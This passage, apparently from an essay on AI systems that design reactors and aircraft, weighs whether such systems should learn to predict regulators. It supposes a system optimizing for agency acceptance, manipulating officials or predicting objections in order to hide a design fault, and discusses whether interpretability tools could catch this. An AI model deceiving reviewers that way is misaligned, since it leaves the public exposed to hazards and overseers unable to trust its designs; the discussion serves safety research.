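Optimizing for acceptance can also make a design worse without deceiving anyone. Reviewers may expect a familiar feature that does harm in a new design, as the hydrogen instruments might have done in NuScale's first reactor. A system that had learned to give the NRC what it usually asked for would have included those instruments.

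Acceptance is much harder to exploit when it depends on a physical test. Understanding Milwaukee's officials could not have changed the depth of the char in the burn tests for Ascent. Acceptance is easier to exploit when it depends on whether an assumption sounds reasonable or a list of possible accidents looks complete. Those are also the questions for which there is the least experience to draw on when a design is new.

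One compromise is to use acceptance only to rule designs out. People could give the system a short list of features that an agency will not consider and let it rank every remaining design by measured hazards. This would avoid much of the wasted search without rewarding a design for being persuasive. It would also exclude any safe design with a listed feature that an agency might have accepted after hearing a good argument, which is a real drawback when the system's purpose is to find designs nobody has thought of.

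### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is partly about speed. A team of specialists can handle a novel design that raises 20 regulatory questions, and the designer doesn't need to know anything about the agency. People may not keep up if the design raises 2,000 and each answer changes it enough to raise more. NuScale's 18 requests suggest the smaller number for a design by human engineers, but they are a poor guide to an AI system's designs, and nobody can count the questions those would raise until they exist. Developers could test both approaches by running the same design system with human intermediaries and with direct access to an agency's documents, then having engineers compare the hazards of the resulting designs without knowing which approach produced each one.

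People also disagree about whether overseers could let a system learn about people and still catch it if it began to manipulate them. Shah is fairly optimistic that they could. Garrabrant is not, and so prefers a ban that inspectors might be able to check. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings would help settle this by showing whether overseers can distinguish a system that predicts an official's objection in order to fix a design from one that predicts it in order to hide the fault. If the tools can only detect that the system is thinking about an official, that would support Garrabrant's ban.

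It is also unclear whether the restriction can hold. The filtering results are encouraging for subjects with clear boundaries, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a prompt can restore what training left out, and every useful design task comes with a prompt. A more direct experiment would be to train a model on physics and engineering alone, give it a few hundred amended requirements from real approvals, and test whether it could predict the next amendment. If it could, it would have formed an implicit model of humans from the requirements themselves.

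Even a restriction that worked might not survive competition, because a company whose system understood the FAA could expect to finish certification sooner than one whose system did not. Regulators could reduce this advantage through what they require in an application. Predicting reviewers would help a company less if the agency demanded destructive tests and independent analysis than if it relied on written argument.
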